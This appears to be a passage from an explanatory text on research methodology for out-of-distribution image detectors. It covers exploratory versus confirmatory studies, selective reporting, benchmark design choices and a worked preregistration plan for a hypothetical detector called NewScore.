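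ASH did just as well on near-OOD data when Mondal and colleagues tuned it without the benchmark's tuning images, which is some evidence that its results generalise. But it led ReAct, the next best detector, by only 0.8 points, and that lead may disappear with retraining. The evidence for extrapolating to other datasets and architectures is much weaker, because ASH fell well behind k-nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 and the medical tasks and did poorly on vision transformers. The test images are also a problem, because many in SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets, contain ImageNet objects.

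This leaves the claim that ASH had the highest average AUROC of 19 post-hoc detectors on two near-OOD test sets, using one ResNet-50 design trained on ImageNet. A reader with a similar network could reasonably put ASH on a shortlist. Choosing it for use requires a further step, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call a decision inference and which depends on the consequences of errors. A wildlife survey may tolerate many false alarms if a person can check the rejected pictures quickly. A hospital with few specialists may not, and would need to know how many scans the detector would send them each day and how many unfamiliar scans it would miss.

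## When does a result suggest a hypothesis, and when does it establish a conclusion?

Narrowing the claim about ASH made it fit the existing evidence. Defending a broader claim requires more evidence, and how much more depends on the claim's logical form.

### What one experiment can settle

A single sound experiment can show that something is possible. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that softmax probabilities can carry information about unfamiliar inputs, and later failures of the softmax detector don't change that. One experiment can also refute a claim that something always happens. ODIN outperformed Mahalanobis distance on Sun and colleagues' photographs of places, so Mahalanobis distance does not always perform best.

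Both inferences require a sound experiment. For example, Balachandran's leaked memos could not show that a detector fails on an unseen class. The claim must also be precise enough for one result to contradict it. If "A always beats B" refers to averages over many retrained networks, a single network on which B wins doesn't refute it.

One result is weak evidence of what usually happens. Suppose we draw datasets at random from some population and detector A beats detector B on every one. If A beats B on a fraction p of the population, the chance of n wins in a row is pⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%. One win rules out only values of p below 5%. Five wins in a row rule out values below 55%, so it takes at least five to support "A beats B more often than not". Supporting "A beats B at least nine times in ten" takes 29 wins in a row.

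It is harder still to establish that method A is best, because the claim compares A with every rival, including those the experimenters left out. "Best" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure and the kinds of input.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Researchers in medicine and psychology have long distinguished between looking for hypotheses and testing them. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to studies of computational methods. Exploratory research looks for patterns and need not start from a definite hypothesis, while confirmatory research tests a precise hypothesis, using a design and analysis fixed in advance and data other than those that suggested the hypothesis.

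In exploratory work, researchers try new datasets and settings to avoid missing something promising, while in confirmatory work they deliberately restrict their choices, mainly to avoid endorsing a method that doesn't work. A significance test doesn't make a study confirmatory, since exploratory studies can include one too.

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, make a similar distinction in deep learning, although they call the hypothesis-testing kind "empirical" research. They also separate three meanings of "reproducible": rerunning the original code gives the same numbers, a new implementation gives statistically similar numbers, or a different experiment leads to the same conclusion. Fixing the random seed helps with the first but not the last, and it can hide how much the result depends on that seed.

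To show the difference, they trained ten image network designs on six datasets, with ten seeds for each combination. They then repeatedly picked one seed per network and ranked the networks by accuracy. On simple datasets such as MNIST, the ranking often changed from one draw to the next. It was more stable on CIFAR-100. Rankings also varied widely between datasets. An exact rerun of a single-seed comparison from this experiment could therefore reproduce a conclusion that another seed or dataset would contradict. These results are compatible with the stable rankings in the ImageNot study, where the networks differed much more in accuracy.

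Many studies are partly exploratory and partly confirmatory. Lange and colleagues describe one that some of them helped to run, a comparison of methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. The team fixed the datasets and methods in advance but had to make other design choices along the way. EleutherAI's practice of developing anomaly detectors on one language model and keeping another for a final check is also partly confirmatory.

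### Why most comparisons are exploratory

In their 2024 position paper *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues argue that most experiments in the field are exploratory but presented as confirmatory. Most comparisons of methods appear in papers that propose a new one. Its inventors have usually tried several versions and kept whichever worked, so their final experiment isn't an independent test. Yet they typically present it as evidence that the new method is better, often with significance tests that don't account for the earlier trials.

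Suppose a new detector is exactly as good as its rival, and its inventors run ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant lead by luck. The chance that at least one shows such a lead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the inventors publish only that comparison, readers will think the chance of a lucky lead was 5%.

Lange and colleagues looked for explicit hypotheses in 115 articles published in two biostatistics journals in 2023 and found them in only one article. No article described any of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and 106 evaluated a method that they also proposed. Many authors described results "as expected", so they presumably had expectations they hadn't written down, which makes the lack of explicit hypotheses weaker evidence than it seems. Both journals also ask for new methods, and neither specialises in machine learning. The survey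 therefore supports Herrmann and colleagues' argument, but we can't infer from it what share of OOD detection papers the argument applies to.

### How a new method gets an advantage

Inventors can favour their own method without intending to deceive. They naturally choose datasets that show what it does well, and they may have developed it on some of the same data. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of such choices for two methods of grouping cancer patients and two of finding genes whose activity differs between conditions. They tested each method with the datasets, competing methods and performance measures from the paper that introduced the other method for the same task.

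Three of the four methods did worse when re-tested. One of the gene methods, SFMEB, had come first in 13 of 15 simulated settings from its own paper but came last in 17 of 24 from the other paper. When Nießl and colleagues changed each part of the design separately, the datasets made the most difference. NEMO, the method that held up, was the only one whose inventors had reused the design of an earlier comparison study. Four methods are too few for a general conclusion, and Nießl and colleagues may have known the methods less well than the inventors did. They did not assume that anyone had rigged a comparison.

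Unequal tuning also gives a new method an advantage. Its inventors know which settings matter and may spend weeks adjusting them, while running older methods with default values. Herrmann and colleagues cite Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), who found that an older design of language model, the LSTM, outperformed more recent ones once its training settings were properly chosen. But unequal tuning doesn't always decide the outcome. In one part of their experiment, Bouthillier and colleagues trained every network with settings from the paper that introduced a variant of ResNet, and the variant still didn't stand out.

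Researchers may also write the hypothesis after seeing the results, which psychologists call HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Suppose a detector beats other detectors on textures but not on photographs of places. Its developers could write an introduction arguing that detecting textures is the important problem, then present the textures result as a successful prediction. The result may be accurate, but it would be stronger evidence if they had made the prediction beforehand, when it could have failed, and readers can't tell whether they did.

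### Reaching almost any rank

Even researchers with no method of their own to promote must decide which datasets to include and how to combine the results. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much such decisions can matter. They reanalysed the survival study mentioned above, which had compared 13 prediction methods on 18 cancer datasets, and varied four choices:

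| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18, or one of eight subsets, such as those with few patients |
| Measure of performance | 2 |
| Treatment of results missing because a method failed to run | 4 |
| Way of combining results across datasets, such as the mean or median | 4 |

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, each defensible for some purpose. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four others came second. The remaining method, Kaplan–Meier, takes no account of differences between patients, but it still reached third place. Ten methods came last or tied for last in at least one combination.

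A researcher would not have to search all 288 combinations to get a flattering result. Nießl and colleagues simulated a researcher who started from the original design and made the four choices one at a time, each time keeping the option that most helped a favoured method. This gave 8 of the 13 methods their best possible rank and brought three more within one place of it. In 11 cases, at most two of the choices made any difference. The choices of datasets and performance measure mattered most.

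This result shows that reasonable choices can almost completely rearrange a ranking, but not that they usually do. Nießl and colleagues warn against generalising from this one study, in which many of the methods performed about equally well and results differed widely between datasets. Some methods still did well much more often than others. For example, a model using only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations. In Klüttermann and colleagues' simulated benchmarks of tabular outlier detection, the two weakest algorithms almost never came first. Selective design can probably move a method above close rivals much more easily than above clearly better ones.

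Testing several models doesn't prevent selective reporting. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran a simulation to test whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could report a consistent effect "across three models" by picking three that agreed and leaving out the rest. The same could happen with detectors if a paper reported results for only three of the six networks tested.

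### An invented study

Suppose a team devises a post-hoc detector called NewScore and tests it on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD data. NewScore has an AUROC of 95%, compared with 92% for k-nearest neighbours on the same network. The test uses 10,000 images of each kind, so the standard error of the 95% from sampling images is only about 0.2 points. The table lists claims the team might make.

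| Claim | What the result does for it |
|---|---|
| NewScore can separate these house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs on this network | Establishes it, if the test has no leak or unintended cue |
| No detector can exceed 90% on this network and these images | Refutes it, on the same condition |
| NewScore beats nearest neighbours on house numbers after retraining | Suggests it |
| NewScore usually beats nearest neighbours on new datasets | Suggests it, but only weakly |
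| NewScore works for the reason its inventors give | Suggests it at most, since other explanations would fit |
| NewScore is the best available detector | Gives almost no support, with only one rival tested |
| NewScore will catch 95% of unfamiliar images in use | Gives no support, since AUROC is not the share of OOD inputs caught |

The small standard error doesn't cover retraining, which made far more difference in Szyc and colleagues' experiments.

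The number of versions the team tried also matters. Suppose they had tried ten versions of NewScore, each of which would average 93% over many retrained networks. If each version's result on any one network varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the ten would score about 95.3% on average. The published 95% would then be an accurate measurement of that version on that network, but about two points too high as a prediction for another retrained network.

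None of this makes the study worthless. It gives other researchers a reason to try NewScore, which is what an exploratory result is for.

### The confirmatory follow-up

A team shouldn't go straight from one dataset pair to a large test, because it doesn't yet know what to predict. Suppose the inventors settle on one version of NewScore and try it on five more collections of photographs, each time leaving some classes out of training to serve as OOD data. NewScore leads nearest neighbours by an average of 3 AUROC points, with a standard deviation of 5 points across collections. This result is still exploratory, but it gives the inventors a hypothesis and a rough idea of how much the lead varies.

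"NewScore is better" is too vague to test as a hypothesis. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), a guide to research on choosing and configuring algorithms, lists "our method is better" as a common pitfall because it doesn't specify where, how or why. A testable version would be: "On classifiers of everyday photographs, NewScore's AUROC on new classes from the same collection is on average more than 1 point higher than that of k-nearest neighbours." The team chooses 1 point because it considers a smaller gain not worth switching for.

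To define the population of configurations, the team lists every public photograph collection with at least 20 classes and 200 images per class, and removes any it used while developing NewScore. It then draws 40 at random. In each collection, it withholds a random fifth of the classes for the test and a further tenth for tuning. People who can't see the detectors' scores check that the training images don't show objects from the withheld classes. For each collection, the team trains a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each with an ordinary recipe and with MixUp, because network design and training recipe have both changed detector rankings before. It uses two seeds for each combination, which gives eight networks per collection and 320 in all.

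The sample size is 40, not 320, because the hypothesis is about new collections and networks trained on the same collection aren't independent. If the lead really averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 5, a study of 40 collections has about an 80% chance of establishing a lead of more than 1 point. If the lead averages exactly 1 point, the chance is 5%. Five collections give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation. If it is really 7 points, the 80% chance drops to about 55%, so a cautious team would plan for more than 40 collections.

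Equal tuning means that both detectors get the same number of trial settings, say 20, and the same withheld classes for comparing them. Someone who didn't invent either detector should run the tuning. Lange and colleagues also suggest blinding, which here could mean labelling the detectors A and B until the analysis is finished.

To reach a decision, the team averages the lead over the eight networks for each collection, which leaves 40 numbers. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for their mean, which leaves out 5% at each end. The hypothesis passes if the whole interval is above 1 point and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the study hasn't settled the question. With a standard deviation of 5, the results might look like this:

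| Average lead | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points | 1.7 to 4.3 | Hypothesis supported |
| 1.5 points | 0.2 to 2.8 | Undecided |
| −0.5 points | −1.8 to 0.8 | Hypothesis refuted |

The middle row is where researchers are most tempted to change the plan, for example by dropping a collection on which NewScore did badly. The plan therefore has to cover awkward cases. If a network fails to reach a stated accuracy, the team drops it for both detectors. If a detector produces no score, its AUROC counts as 50%. The team also predicts a positive average lead for each of the four combinations of network and recipe. If nearest neighbours does better with one of them, the team can still claim a lead on average but can't recommend NewScore for every kind of network in the study.

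Finally, the team preregisters the plan, which means publishing it with a time stamp before running the test. Some machine-learning researchers already do this. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of neural networks that represent fluids, describes test sets that code kept sealed until the registered plan was in place and unmodified. It also labels each result as confirmatory, exploratory or chosen after the fact. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a language model retains during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also lists results specified beforehand as evidence against its theory, and reports that two of the seven applicable ones occurred.

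If NewScore passes, the conclusion applies to new classes in public collections of photographs, with the networks and training recipes used in the study. It doesn't apply to medical scans or to the images of house numbers that prompted the investigation.

### Why repeating the exploratory study is not enough

Running the original NewScore experiment again with ten new seeds would take far fewer resources. If the AUROC stayed near 95%, the team could be fairly confident that NewScore detects house numbers on that kind of network. But all ten runs would use the same two datasets, so any peculiarity of the house-number images that helps NewScore would help it in every run.

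*Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (2026) reports a confirmatory test with criteria fixed in advance and five fresh seeds for most of the experiment. It describes the result as confirmation only at the level of seeds, because the exploratory and confirmatory phases used the same 498 documents.

New data don't solve the problem either if researchers can still choose which comparison to report. Suppose two teams each run ten comparisons of equally good detectors and report whichever most favours the new one. Each team has a 40% chance of finding a significant lead by luck, so the chance that both do is about 16%. If each had run a single comparison fixed in advance, that chance would have been 0.25%. Two successes from flexible searches are therefore much weaker evidence than two successful predictions. Lange and colleagues argue more generally that exploration and confirmation need different designs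 because they have different purposes.

Exact replications are still useful because they can expose a coding error or a lucky seed, and Herrmann and colleagues want journals to publish more replications. A replication can also count as confirmatory if it specifies the earlier claim in advance and tests that claim on new data.

### Is confirmatory research worth the trouble?

Confirmatory studies can require a lot of computing. Bouthillier and colleagues' comparison of ten networks took as much as training over 7,000 networks in full, mostly because they tuned every network equally on every dataset. The NewScore follow-up needs only 320 networks, since post-hoc detectors can share them, and testing a third or fourth detector would add little computing. Most new detectors don't need such a study. Herrmann and colleagues point to a proposal for statistical methods that resembles the phases of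 drug development, in which a method moves from a first idea to narrow tests, then to broader ones, and finally to studies of when to prefer it. Only detectors that do well in the less demanding tests would go on to the more demanding ones. For very large models, even one extra training run may require too much computing, in which case a paper should make a narrower claim.

Some people argue that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of variations without anyone noticing. Sharing the code doesn't solve this, since readers can rerun the published version but can't see the abandoned ones.

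Confirmatory research may reward fairly dull questions, such as whether one detector leads another by more than a point, though the answers matter to anyone choosing between detectors. It can also test explanations. Krumpl and colleagues found that ReAct lost its advantage over the maximum logit with a training recipe that largely removed the activation pattern ReAct relies on. Researchers could measure this pattern in networks trained with new recipes, predict which of them ReAct will do badly on, and only then run the detector. Correct predictions would support the explanation and help users of untested networks. The greater obstacle may be getting such work published. Herrmann and colleagues argue that reviewers favour new methods and better scores over careful tests of existing methods.

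Exploration drives much of the field's progress, and Bouthillier and colleagues defend it with the example of batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors thought it worked by making the inputs to each layer change less as training went on. Their experiments were too limited to establish that, and later research found that the explanation was probably wrong, but the technique proved very useful for training large networks. Requiring a confirmatory study before publication could have delayed it considerably. But several groups built new methods on the idea of normalisation before anyone had properly tested why it worked. Preregistration wouldn't have prevented the discovery, since it allows exploration if researchers label it as exploration.

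A deeper objection is that the field may not be ready for strict confirmation. Researchers rarely have a theory that predicts which detector will perform best, and nobody has defined the population of datasets that a comparison should represent. Lange and colleagues answer the first point by noting that large clinical trials often test drugs without a strong theory of how they work. A series of earlier studies makes those trials possible, however, and they accept that research on computational methods doesn't fully have such a series yet. The second point is harder to answer, since even the NewScore team's public collections may not resemble a user's own photographs.

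Preregistration also gives less protection here than in medicine. A drug trial's results don't exist until patients take the drug, whereas anyone can secretly run a detector on a public dataset and register the "prediction" afterwards. In the template, Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose all their pilot tests, but admits that dishonest researchers can lie. It would be safer if a detector's inventors published their final code and another group then tested it on images collected after the publication date.
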